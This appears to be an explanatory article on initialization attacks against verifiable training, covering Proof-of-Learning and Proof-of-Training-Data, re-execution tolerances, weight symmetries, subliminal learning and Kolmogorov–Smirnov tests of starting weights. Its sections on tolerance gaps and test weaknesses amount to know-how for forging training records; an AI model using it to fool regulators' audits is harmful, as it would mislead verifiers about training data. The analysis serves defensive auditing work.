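# Initialization attacks on verifiable training: starting weights that look random but lie near a target model

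## What does a verifier check when a developer proves how a model was trained?

Verifiable training is a family of methods that let the developer of a machine-learning model, called the prover, convince an outside party, called the verifier, that the model came from a stated training process. The prover hands over a training transcript, which is a record of the data, its order, the training settings and copies of the model saved along the way. The verifier tests that record, ideally with much less computation than the training required.

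Every transcript begins with the starting weights, the numbers inside the model before training. Honest developers usually draw them at random. In an initialization attack, the prover instead chooses weights that make it easier to reach a model it already has through training that looks legitimate.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes proofs of training for regulators who need to know whether a developer trained on, say, texts about writing cyber-exploits, and for states that do not take each other's word about military AI systems. The earlier *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) addresses two commercial problems. Someone may steal a model and claim to have trained it, and a hired contractor may return a model without having done the work.

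### Weights, training steps and noise

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers, called weights, sums the products and usually passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights, so each one needs a starting value. Developers normally draw these values from a bell curve or a uniform distribution centred on zero, and their main choice is how wide to make it.

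Kaiming initialization is a common way to set the variance of the starting weights in networks that use the rectifier, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It comes from *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) and is named after the first author, Kaiming He. Each output of a layer is a sum of n products of an input x and a weight w, where n is the layer's fan-in. If the weights are independent with mean zero, the variance of that sum is n · Var(w) · E[x²]. The rectifier in the preceding layer sets the negative half of a symmetric signal to zero, so E[x²] is half the variance of that layer's sums. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the signal by ½ · n · Var(w). Over dozens of layers, the signal explodes if this factor is above 1 and vanishes if it is below 1. Setting the factor to 1 gives Var(w) = 2/n, a standard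 deviation of √(2/n).

In a layer that slides 3×3 filters over an input with 64 channels, each output depends on 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 inputs, so the rule sets the standard deviation of the starting weights to √(2/576), or about 0.059. If the layer has 64 filters, it has 36,864 weights, and roughly 95% of them will start between −0.12 and 0.12. The rule sets only this spread, and each individual value is chosen at random. For a network with ten of these sliding-filter (convolutional) layers, He and colleagues calculate that a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 would shrink the training signal, on its way back from the tenth layer to the second, to about 1/17,000 of what their rule gives.

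Software generates the random starting weights with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands a short number called the seed into as many random-looking values as needed. The same generator and seed always produce the same starting weights.

Training then proceeds in small steps. At each step the software takes a batch of examples, measures the model's average error on them (the loss), and computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss rises. It moves each weight a little the other way:

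W_t = W_(t−1) − η · gradient

Here η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient of 0.2 changes a weight of 0.050 to 0.048. In their main experiment, Jia and colleagues train a small image classifier called ResNet-20 on the 50,000 pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset in batches of 128. Each epoch, or pass through all the data, takes 390 steps, so 200 epochs take 78,000. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during such a run, partly so that they can resume after a crash.

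Once the weights, batch and settings are fixed, each training step is mathematically deterministic, but its result can vary on real hardware because computers round. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest finite number is 65,504. Let a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1. Then (a + b) + c is 1. But b + c should be −65,503, which this format cannot represent, so the machine rounds it to −65,504 and a + (b + c) is 0. Graphics processors add up long lists of products, and the order and rounding differ from chip to chip. For one short product of two vectors, whose exact value is 0.002, an NVIDIA L40S returns 0 and an A100 returns 0.0020. Differences of this size can build up over a training run and change the final weights.

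### Proof-of-Learning

Repeating the whole training and comparing the results is too expensive to be a practical check. Choi and colleagues observe that a government that audited this way would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Noise also undermines the comparison. If the verifier draws its own starting weights, the comparison is meaningless, because two honest runs from different random starts end at different and equally valid weights, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck*. Cryptography can prove that each step followed from the last without repeating the training, but it remains slow. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, cite a 2025 system that needs up to a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

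Proof-of-Learning, the scheme that Jia and colleagues proposed, avoids most of this by having the verifier repeat short stretches of training from the prover's own checkpoints. The prover saves the weights every k steps. For every step, it records which examples were in the batch, the settings used, and a signature of the examples. The signature prevents a prover that keeps its data private for now from later inventing a dataset to fit the record. The prover encrypts the whole transcript so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and can publish a timestamp, which stops a rival from copying the proof and claiming to have had it first.

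The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the developer claims to have drawn them at random, the verifier runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how well the values in each layer fit the distribution the developer named. If the developer started from an already trained model, it must provide a separate proof for that model.

The verifier then re-executes part of the training. In each epoch, it selects the Q pairs of neighbouring checkpoints that are furthest apart. For each pair, it loads the first checkpoint, trains for k steps on the recorded batches, and compares the result with the second checkpoint the prover reported. The proof fails if any result is further from the reported checkpoint than a set tolerance.

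Checking only the largest updates saves work and is meant to catch fraudulent records pieced together from unrelated training runs. Such a record must contain a jump from one run to the other, while honest training moves in small steps because large ones overshoot. When Jia and colleagues built such a record, the jump was about as long as the distance between two unrelated models and far longer than any genuine update. Checking the largest update in each epoch, 200 steps in all, was enough to find it. Re-executing 200 steps picked at random would have found it with probability 1/390.

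How much computation this saves depends on how often the prover stores a checkpoint. The verifier repeats Q · k of the S steps in each epoch. With a checkpoint at every step and Q = 1, the verifier repeats 1 step in 390, about a quarter of a percent of the training, but the prover must store 78,000 copies of the model. With one checkpoint per epoch, the prover needs much less storage, but checking even one segment in every epoch means repeating the entire run.

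The rule is also predictable. Jia and colleagues concede that a prover who knows Q can adapt to it, and they suggest a larger budget or some random checks on top. More recent schemes rely on random draws that happen only after the prover has committed to its record. In the version of Nguyen and colleagues, if the prover never computed a share s of the run, ten random segments all miss the gap with probability at most (1 − s)^10. That is 0.1% when half the run is missing but 35% when a tenth is, and catching the latter case 95% of the time takes 29 segments. Random draws are good at finding fraud spread across a run and poor at finding one bad segment; the largest-update rule is close to the reverse. (The same scheme has the verifier train a full reference model of its own, so that it costs 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining. Not every current proposal is cheap.)

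### Where to set the tolerance

Since honest re-execution never lands exactly on the reported checkpoint, everything depends on how much error the verifier forgives. Jia and colleagues bracket the tolerance between two measured quantities. The lower one is the reproduction error, the distance between a reported checkpoint and the verifier's honest repetition of it. The upper one is the reference distance, which separates two models that independent parties have trained to completion on the same data with the same architecture, but from different random starts and with batches in a different order. Models that far apart have nothing to do with each other. The condition is

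largest reproduction error < tolerance < reference distance

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the reference distance is about 71.4 in the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line distance with one coordinate per weight. The reproduction error is about 0.001 of that distance for single steps, and 0.955 of it for a whole run of 78,000 steps.

The second figure comes from a repeated run with the same starting weights, the same batches in the same order and the same settings. Rounding noise alone left it almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Software options that force deterministic arithmetic reduced the error to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They did not help on the larger ResNet-50. The verifier therefore has to check training in segments, restarting each from a checkpoint in the transcript so that noise accumulates only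 briefly.

The inequality does not determine where between 0.001 and 1 the threshold should lie. Jia and colleagues suggest the average size of a few gradient updates as a rule of thumb. Choi and colleagues, following earlier work, drop the reference distance and divide the error by how far the segment moved, averaging the reported and repeated movement. This improves the check for short segments. A fabricated checkpoint that copies the previous one differs from the honest result by one segment's movement, which may be a tiny fraction of the distance between unrelated models. On the newer scale, the same forgery scores 2, while an honest segment should score near 0.

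Noise still limits how small the tolerance can be. Nguyen and colleagues set theirs at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest run, again measured relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. For one of their architectures, an image classifier whose arithmetic is not reproducible bit for bit, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across runs. In one case, a segment passed although the prover had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

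Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, argue that a single distance between weights is the wrong thing to measure, because a deviation concentrated in a few weights hardly changes it. They instead compare the full distribution of differences between gradients, and calibrate the acceptable range by replaying honest training on different processors. In their tests, an adversary who knew the rules passed the original Proof-of-Learning check even when the verifier re-executed single steps, but failed the OVIG check with segments of 2,000 steps. They tested their own method against attacks they chose, but the results still make it hard to treat a generous weight-distance tolerance as safe.

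### Proof-of-Training-Data

Proof-of-Learning establishes that somebody did the computation to train a model, but a regulator usually wants to know what data the model learned from. Choi and colleagues call this the Proof-of-Training-Data problem. Suppose a prover has trained on a dataset D* and obtained the target model, with final weights W*. If D* breaks the rules, the prover would like to report some other dataset D in a training record, or transcript, that still ends in W*. A false transcript that the verifier accepts is called a spoof. A valid protocol must, with high probability, accept honest transcripts and reject any that name a dataset other than D*.

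A proof of training has to meet two conditions. *Uniqueness* means that the prover cannot find a second dataset, with matching settings, that would honestly produce the same final weights W* through a valid series of checkpoints. *Faithfulness* means that the verifier can detect when the reported checkpoints could not have come from training on the reported data. Re-executing training steps helps check faithfulness but does little for uniqueness, because every step in a transcript that violates uniqueness may be real: the prover did train on the reported dataset D, from the reported starting weights, and did reach W*. To rule out such transcripts, including those from initialization attacks, the protocol has to restrict which training runs count as acceptable.

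Choi and colleagues offer heuristic tests and do not claim to have a protocol that provably meets the definition. They accept that any verifier working on a small budget will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs from the reported one in only a handful of examples. They aim to catch provers who misreport a substantial fraction of the training data.

Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data also differ in whom they must stop. Proof-of-Learning requires that a spoof cost, on average, at least as much as honest training. A cheat who spends that much gains nothing, and Jia and colleagues even call redoing the training an "honest spoof". Proof-of-Training-Data must hold against every computationally feasible adversary. Suppose a developer spends $10 million training on forbidden data and then $30 million constructing a clean-looking transcript that ends in the same weights. Proof-of-Learning's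 standard is still met, since the forgery cost three times as much as the original training, but Proof-of-Training-Data has failed completely. A developer with a valuable enough model might consider the money well spent.

The adversary also knows more in Proof-of-Training-Data than in the ownership dispute. A thief has the stolen weights and perhaps the data, but not the random choices the owner made in training. In Proof-of-Training-Data the adversary is the trainer, so it has the finished model and the true transcript, and it can take as long as it wants before writing the false one. An argument that some spoof would take a thief too much computation may therefore not apply here.

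### Training that begins at the finished weights

The simplest false transcript gives the final weights as the starting weights, W0 = W*. Choi and colleagues use it to show how easy forgery is when nothing constrains the starting weights. Jia and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which a thief trains a stolen model for a few more steps and presents the owner's final weights as a "lucky" random initialization. Because the thief really ran those steps, the verifier can re-execute all of them, with the tightest tolerance its hardware allows, and find no fault.

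Re-execution, however accurate, cannot show where the starting weights came from, because a training step depends only on the current weights, the batch and the settings. Checking a segment therefore confirms only that one checkpoint follows from another. A chain of such checks works like a proof by induction, so it needs a base case. Liu and Sharma use this form of argument to show that their protocol accepts every honest run, and their base case is a starting state that the verifier already holds. In Su and colleagues' setting, the customer similarly publishes the initial checkpoint as part of the job, before the contractor begins.

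A developer who trains from scratch has no such fixed point. The developer is supposed to draw the starting weights, W0, at random, so the verifier cannot know in advance what they should be. A random draw would practically never produce a finished model, but the verifier sees only the weights and not the draw, so it needs other evidence that they were drawn at random. Jia and colleagues apply the statistical test to each layer. Choi and colleagues have the prover derive the weights from a seed, so that the verifier can recompute them.

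## Why does the starting point affect which model training reaches?

In the simplest models, the starting point makes no lasting difference. Linear regression predicts an output as a weighted sum of the inputs. Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row for each of n examples, and y the list of correct outputs. Half the average squared error has the gradient Hw − Xᵀy/n, where H = XᵀX/n. Suppose gradient descent runs on the full dataset from two different starts, u₀ and v₀. The term containing y is the same in both runs, so it cancels in the difference between them:

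u_t − v_t = (I − ηH)^t · (u₀ − v₀)

If the data determine every weight and the learning rate η is small enough, the gap shrinks towards zero. With a single weight, H = 1 and η = 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the gap, so two runs that start 10 apart are within 0.0003 of each other after 100 steps.

When there is too little data to determine every weight, the trained weights depend partly on where they started. For example, a linear model with two weights might be trained on a single example with inputs 1 and 1 and correct output 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly. Each gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed throughout training. Training that starts at (0, 0) therefore ends at (1, 1), while training that starts at (4, 0) ends at (3, −1).

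Deep networks often have far more weights than training examples. For instance, the image classifier VGG-16 has 14.7 million weights, and researchers commonly train it on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10. Deep networks have a second source of ambiguity that more data cannot remove.

### Reordering the units of a layer

Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b). Row i of W₁ and entry i of b hold the incoming weights and the offset of hidden unit i, and column i of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. The non-linear function σ acts on each unit separately. Now put the units in a different order and move their weights with them. If P is the permutation matrix that performs the reordering, W₁ becomes PW₁, b becomes Pb and W₂ becomes W₂Pᵀ. The new network computes

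W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x + Pb) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x + b) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b)

The first step holds because applying σ before or after the reordering gives the same result. The second holds because Pᵀ undoes P. The reordered weights therefore compute the same function as the original weights.

Swapping two hidden units in a network can move its weights a long way without changing its outputs. For example, let f(x) = 3·r(2x) + 5·r(−x), where r is the rectifier. This network returns 6 at x = 1 and 5 at x = −1. Swapping its two hidden units changes the incoming weights from (2, −1) to (−1, 2) and the outgoing weights from (3, 5) to (5, 3), but the outputs stay the same. The two sets of weights are about 5.1 apart in Euclidean distance, and averaging them gives a different model, which returns 4 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1.

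The units in a layer of 512 can be arranged in 512! equivalent ways, or about 10^1166. Multiplying the counts for each layer gives the total for the network. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts this total at 10^55,109 for the image classifier ResNet50, compared with about 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

Gradient descent preserves these arrangements. Write Π for the reordering as it acts on the full list of weights W. Since the loss is the same before and after, L(ΠW) = L(W), and differentiating both sides gives ∇L(ΠW) = Π∇L(W). A training step from the reordered weights is therefore

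ΠW − η∇L(ΠW) = Π(W − η∇L(W))

which is the reordered result of the original step. The same holds for the next step and every later one. With the same batches and settings, and leaving rounding aside, a reordered start leads to the equally reordered finish.

When a developer draws the weights of a layer independently from one distribution, every arrangement of the start is equally likely, and so is every arrangement of the finish. The data cannot favour one over another. But the target model W* is one particular arrangement, and a verifier that compares weights position by position would treat a reordered copy of it as a different model. (Arguments that an imposed start keeps a prover away from its target build on these symmetries.)

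### When the destination settles

The start does not decide everything, because the order of the data also steers the run. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how much. They made two copies of a randomly initialized network and trained both on the same dataset, but with different batch orders and different random alterations of the images. They then examined the models on the straight line between the two finished sets of weights, A and B. The error barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error at its ends:

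max over α of E(αA + (1 − α)B) − ½[E(A) + E(B)], with α between 0 and 1

If the barrier is close to zero, A and B are linearly mode connected ("mode" here means a low point of the loss). Frankle and colleagues counted any barrier below two percentage points as zero. They evaluated 30 points on each line and averaged over three starts with three runs each.

Only the smallest network, a handwritten-digit classifier called LeNet, passed from a random start. For all the larger networks, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. So two runs that start from the same weights can end at weights that no straight low-error path connects.

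The result changed when Frankle and colleagues trained the network for a while before copying it. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 needed 2,000 steps, or 3% of its training, before the two copies reliably ended in the same linearly connected region. VGG-16 needed 1.5%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Inception-v3 needed 16% and ResNet-50 needed 20%. For the CIFAR-10 networks, giving every copy a full-length run made no difference, so the change was not merely due to later copies having less time to drift apart.

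After 3% of a network's training, the region it will end in is largely determined. A prover that can pass off such weights as random has therefore largely chosen the region, which the random draw was supposed to determine. Both copies in the experiment always trained on the same dataset, so it did not test whether the region would stay the same if the prover switched to other data.

Two models can be connected by a curved path of nearly constant error even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. Earlier work found such paths between networks trained from different random starts, and Frankle and colleagues expected them between all of their own networks.

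### Matching networks from different starts

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most of the apparent separation between trained networks comes from the order of their units, so reordering one network's units to match another's would usually remove the barrier between them. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this on pairs of networks trained with different random starts and different batch orders. Their fastest method uses only the weights. It goes through the layers one at a time, reordering the second network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the first's, and repeats until nothing improves. This takes seconds to minutes.

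The matching removed the barrier for networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 it did so only for very wide versions of ResNet-20, and on ImageNet it reduced the barrier by 67%. Early in training, Ainsworth and colleagues could not find any reordering that connected two networks. They also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering connects, so the effect depends on which solutions training reaches as well as on the architecture.

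More recent papers have qualified the result. *BUMP* (2026) points out that the original demonstration covered only networks with one type of internal normalization and 16 to 32 times the usual width, although Jordan and colleagues extended it to other types of normalization in 2022. According to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), width may have contributed more than reordering, because a plain average of two networks, without reordering, improves steadily as the networks get wider until it performs as well as the originals.

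Permutations are too narrow a class of symmetry for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) also allowed rotations and other invertible changes of the internal coordinates, and found paths with little or no barrier between separately trained GPT-2 models. According to the summary in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), straight-line connections typically fail in the raw weights but often appear once one accounts for the symmetries.

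At ordinary widths, it is still unclear how much of the difference between two honestly trained models comes only from the order of their units. A failed search for a matching order is weak evidence that none exists, because nobody can try all 10^55,109 arrangements. Some of the difference must come from ordering, though, and this affects how to interpret the reference distance used by Jia and colleagues, which is the distance between two unrelated models of the same architecture. It compares weights position by position, so it partly measures differences in how similar units are ordered. Starting weights that already have the target's ordering remove that part of the distance before training begins.

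### Students that start where their teacher started

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait between models through training data that shows little or no trace of it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example. A teacher model instructed to love owls continues lists of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers then often names the owl as its favourite animal.

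Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that share a start. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its core. Both models begin at weights θ₀, and the teacher's training moves it by Δ to θ₀ + Δ. The student then takes one gradient step towards reproducing the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. Let J be the matrix of rates at which those outputs change with each weight, measured at θ₀. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, and the student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's movement is then proportional to

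Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

Because a square is never negative, the student's step never points away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. It points partly towards the teacher unless the teacher's training left its outputs on those inputs unchanged to first order.

The proof assumes that both models start at the same weights. With a different start, the student's outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to what the teacher learned, and the student's matrix J also differs. The overlap is then no longer a square, so it can have either sign. The proof also covers only one small step near the common start. Zhang and Chen stress that it does not guarantee that a full training run stays aligned with the teacher's movement. In their experiments with small networks, transfer first improved as the teacher moved further from the start, then declined once the teacher had moved too far for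 the approximation to hold.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts beyond the first training step. Their teacher and student were digit classifiers with the same starting weights, each with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher to classify digits, and trained the student only to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 repetitions, the student averaged 55.3% accuracy on real digits, where guessing gives about 10%, though single runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

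The pull towards the teacher's skill was very weak at each step. The student's gradient was nearly perpendicular to the gradient for recognizing digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the small component along the digit-recognition gradient from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student learned the three extra outputs just as well.

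Results for language models are less consistent. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared pairs of small models that share or differ in starting weights and original training data. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student. "Data" means the order of the data for the Pythia models and the choice of texts for the OLMo models.

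| Teacher and student have the same | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Start and data | 97% | 86% |
| Start only | 47% | 37% |
| Data only | 16% | 48% |
| Neither | 19% | 37% |

In Pythia, a common start clearly helps. In OLMo, it helps only when the data is the same as well. Transfer without a common start also contradicts the earlier impression, based on negative results from Cloud and colleagues, that a common start might be necessary. (Tang and colleagues also discovered that some published Pythia models meant to differ in their starting weights did not actually do so, and had to train replacements. Even a cooperative developer can get its record of the start wrong.)

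Part of the explanation may be that traits can pass from teacher to student in several ways. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, with each of 16 randomly drawn output layers, a student with the teacher's starting weights acquired the trait more strongly than one with different starting weights. A trait carried by the vocabulary, however, passed to both kinds of student. Tang and colleagues found that random lists that preserved only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers kept 40–92% of the transfer between identical Pythia models. Transfer through number frequencies might not need a common start, but these lists kept only 5–36% of the transfer in OLMo, the family in which the start seems to matter less, so frequencies cannot be the full explanation.

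A common starting point is also not sufficient for a trait to transfer. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student that could adjust all its weights named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for one limited to a very simple kind of adjustment. Studies disagree about the effect of the training algorithm. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer with plain gradient descent, but Tang and colleagues obtained it by raising the learning rate.

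The theorem matters more for verification than the experiments on animal preferences do. It shows that training on data with no visible connection to a model can move another model's weights towards that model's if the two start from the same weights, so a verifier cannot rule this out by reading the dataset. The experiments mostly measure behaviour, and a student that has picked up its teacher's preference for owls may still have weights far from the teacher's. That would not be enough for a false transcript, which has to end within the tolerance of W*.

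### Starts that lead to worse models

The starting weights can also affect how good the finished model is. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained networks to memorize random labels for their training images, then used the resulting weights as the start for ordinary training on the correct labels. With plain gradient descent on small batches, ResNet18 fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly from both random weights and these pretrained ones. Its accuracy on new images was 84.8% when it started from random weights and 56.0% when it started from the pretrained ones.

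From the random start, ResNet18 moved a distance equal to 0.95 of the length of its final weight vector. From the bad start, the fraction was only 0.21, apparently because a nearby solution already fitted the training labels. Once a network fits its data perfectly, the gradient vanishes, so plain training does not move the weights on to a better solution. *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019) shows that deliberately harmful starting weights can limit accuracy to around 50% while the loss during training looks normal.

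Common training practices remove most of the effect. When Liu and colleagues randomly altered the images and added an ℓ2 penalty, which continually shrinks the weights, ResNet18 scored 94.7% from the random start and 94.2% from the bad one. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), adding random errors to the labels during training raised a network from 48% test accuracy to within one percentage point of the normal result.

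The ℓ2 penalty weakens the effect of any special start. Each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty, before adding the effect of the data. With the learning rates and penalty that Liu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and without momentum, these factors multiply to about 0.04 over the 350 epochs, so only about 4% of the original weights would remain as a direct contribution to the final ones. The start can still affect the final weights through the gradients it leads to. But unlike a short run with no penalty, a run with a strong penalty has to keep rebuilding its weights from the data.

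### Distance and the size of each step

Suppose a transcript's checkpoints lead from W₀ to W* in n segments. The total length of the segments is at least the straight-line distance D between W₀ and W*, so their average length is at least D/n. Starting near the target makes D smaller, so the reported segments can be shorter.

The distance D from the starting weights to the target matters because the verifier accepts some error in every segment. A run might have 200 segments and a fixed tolerance of 0.1. If D is 70, about the distance Jia and colleagues measured between unrelated ResNet-20 models, the weights must move at least 0.35 per segment on average, well above the tolerance. If D is 7, they can move an average of only 0.035. That is less than the error the verifier accepts, so re-running a segment can no longer show whether training on the reported data caused the movement.

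A relative tolerance, like the one Choi and colleagues use, partly closes this gap. If the verifier accepts an error of at most a fraction r of each segment's movement, shorter segments get a smaller allowance, and the errors over the whole run can add up to at most about r times the length of the path. But training rarely moves in a straight line, so the path can be much longer than D. With r = 0.1 and a path of length 100, the errors could cover a distance of 10 if they all pointed the same way. That is more than enough for the near start but far too little for the distant one. At r = 0.84, the loosest tolerance that Nguyen and colleagues report, the bound is 84, which would be enough for both.

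## How do statistical tests check that starting weights are random?

The verifier cannot see the random draw, but it can check whether the weights in each layer follow the claimed distribution. If a developer says a layer's weights came from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 68% of them should lie between −0.05 and 0.05, and about 16% should lie above 0.05. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the actual and expected shares of weights below every possible value and reduces the comparison to a single number.

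### The largest gap between two curves

Let F(x) be the probability that a draw from the claimed distribution is x or less, and let F_n(x) be the share of the layer's n weights that are x or less. F is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. F_n is a staircase, called the empirical cumulative curve, that rises by 1/n at each weight. The test statistic D is the largest vertical gap between them:

D = sup |F_n(x) − F(x)|

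where sup stands for the supremum, here the largest gap over all values of x.

For example, take four weights, −0.06, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, that supposedly came from the normal distribution above. Just below −0.01, F_n is 0.25 because one of the four weights is smaller. The normal distribution puts 42% of draws below −0.01, so the gap is 0.17. This is the largest gap for these four weights, so D = 0.17. To find D in a real layer, software sorts the weights and compares the two curves just before and just after each step of the staircase.

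Honest weights never match the curve exactly, so the verifier needs to know how large a gap chance can produce. The p-value is the probability that n honest draws would give a gap at least as large as the observed one. For large n and small p, it is approximately

p ≈ 2 · exp(−2nD²)

A verifier that tests at the 1% level rejects the layer when p is below 0.01, which happens when D exceeds √(ln 200 / (2n)), or about 1.63/√n. An honest layer has a 1% chance of exceeding this limit. A layer can also have a high p-value in this comparison even if its weights are not random.

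The same limit applies to any continuous distribution, because replacing each weight w with F(w) turns weights drawn from F into uniform numbers between 0 and 1 and leaves the gaps unchanged. But the verifier has to fix F beforehand. If it estimated the standard deviation from the submitted weights, it could no longer detect a wrong standard deviation, and the usual limit would be too loose.

Software engineers use the test to catch mistakes. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) recommends it for checking code that converts uniform random numbers into other distributions, because faulty code can produce the wrong distribution even when the generator works correctly. A verifier's task is harder because the person supplying the numbers may want them to pass the test.

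### A layer of 10,000 weights

Suppose a developer claims to have drawn 10,000 weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the weights and that of the claimed normal distribution. An honest draw typically gives a gap of about 0.008, and only about 1% of honest draws exceed the limit of 1.63/√10,000, or about 0.016.

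Suppose the developer instead submits the layer's finished weights, which still follow a bell curve but have a standard deviation of 0.06. The claimed and actual cumulative distributions are furthest apart at about 0.055 on either side of zero. Under the claimed distribution, 86.3% of the weights would be below 0.055, but only 81.9% of the finished weights are. The gap of 0.044 is nearly three times the limit, and the p-value is about 3 in 10^17, so the layer fails the test.

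The gap reaches the limit if the standard deviation is about 0.0535, only 7% too large, or if 0.002 is added to every weight. The test also detects repeated values. If a share q of the weights is exactly zero, the staircase jumps by q at that point while the smooth curve does not, so D must be at least q/2. In this layer, the test rejects the weights if more than about 3.3% of them share any one value. Jia and colleagues therefore expect it to reject starting weights taken from a pruned model, in which someone has set many weights to zero to save computation.

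### The test in Proof-of-Learning

The verifier in Proof-of-Learning calculates each layer's expected weight distribution from the layer's dimensions and the initialization scheme the developer named. It rejects the whole proof if any layer's weights fail a statistical test against that distribution.

The developer must choose its initialization scheme from a public list of established ones. Otherwise, it could invent a scheme whose distribution matched the histogram of its finished weights, and those weights would easily pass the test.

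To find out how soon training makes weights fail the test, Jia and colleagues ran it after each early update of an ordinary training run. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the smallest p-value among the layers fell below 0.01 after an average of 7 ± 3.9 updates, when the model's accuracy was 10.5% and guessing would give 10%. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 categories, it fell below 0.01 after one update, when accuracy was 1.1% and guessing would give 1%. The test therefore detects ordinary training well before the model has learned anything useful.

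Layer size probably explains part of the difference between the two networks. The largest layers of ResNet-20 have 36,864 weights each, so the limit is 0.0085. The largest layers of ResNet-50 have about 2.36 million each, which lowers the limit to 0.0011, so a very slight change in the distribution is enough to exceed it.

Jia and colleagues also tested weights obtained by running training backwards. They trained a model for 50 steps, then worked back from the result, looking at each stage for earlier weights that would have led to the later ones. After 50 backward steps they applied the KS test to the supposed start:

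| | Average p-value | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.044 | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 0 |

Jia and colleagues describe all of these values as far below the threshold, but the CIFAR-10 average of 0.044 is above the threshold of 0.01. The starting weights still fail because the rule uses the layer with the lowest p-value. The average is also suspicious, because the p-values of honest layers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and should average close to 0.5.

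The two experiments used ordinary training and backward steps, neither of which was designed to make the weights pass the KS test. The results show that starting weights fail when no one has tried to make them pass, but they provide little evidence about weights prepared with the test in mind. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes existing schemes across the field for basing their criteria on intuition or observation, without a clear analysis of which attacks those criteria stop.

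### False alarms across many layers

Testing every layer makes the verifier more likely to reject an honest start. If each test wrongly rejects 1% of honest starts and there are 50 independent layers, an honest start passes every test with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%, so about 39% of honest starts fail at least one test.

The code that Jia and colleagues published has this problem. It computes one p-value for each block of weights or biases and rejects the starting weights if the smallest p-value is below 0.01. ResNet-20 has 21 such blocks and ResNet-50 has 55, so the code can be expected to reject about 19% and 42% of honest starting weights, respectively. Yet Jia and colleagues require that an honest proof pass their scheme with high probability.

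These false alarms should also have made about a fifth of the ResNet-20 runs in the training experiment fail before the first update, which would lower the average of 7 if Jia and colleagues counted those runs. The ResNet-50 result is harder to attribute to chance, because every run failed at the first update and chance alone would have caught fewer than half.

Jia and colleagues say that correcting for multiple tests is needed only if the layers are not initialized independently. This is a mistake, because each independent layer adds its own chance of a false alarm, which raises the error rate from 1% for one layer to 39% for 50. If all 50 layers were copies of one another, they would pass or fail together, and the error rate would stay at 1%.

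The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 50 layers, the verifier rejects a layer only if its p-value is below 0.0002. The overall false-alarm rate is then at most 1%, whether or not the layers are independent.

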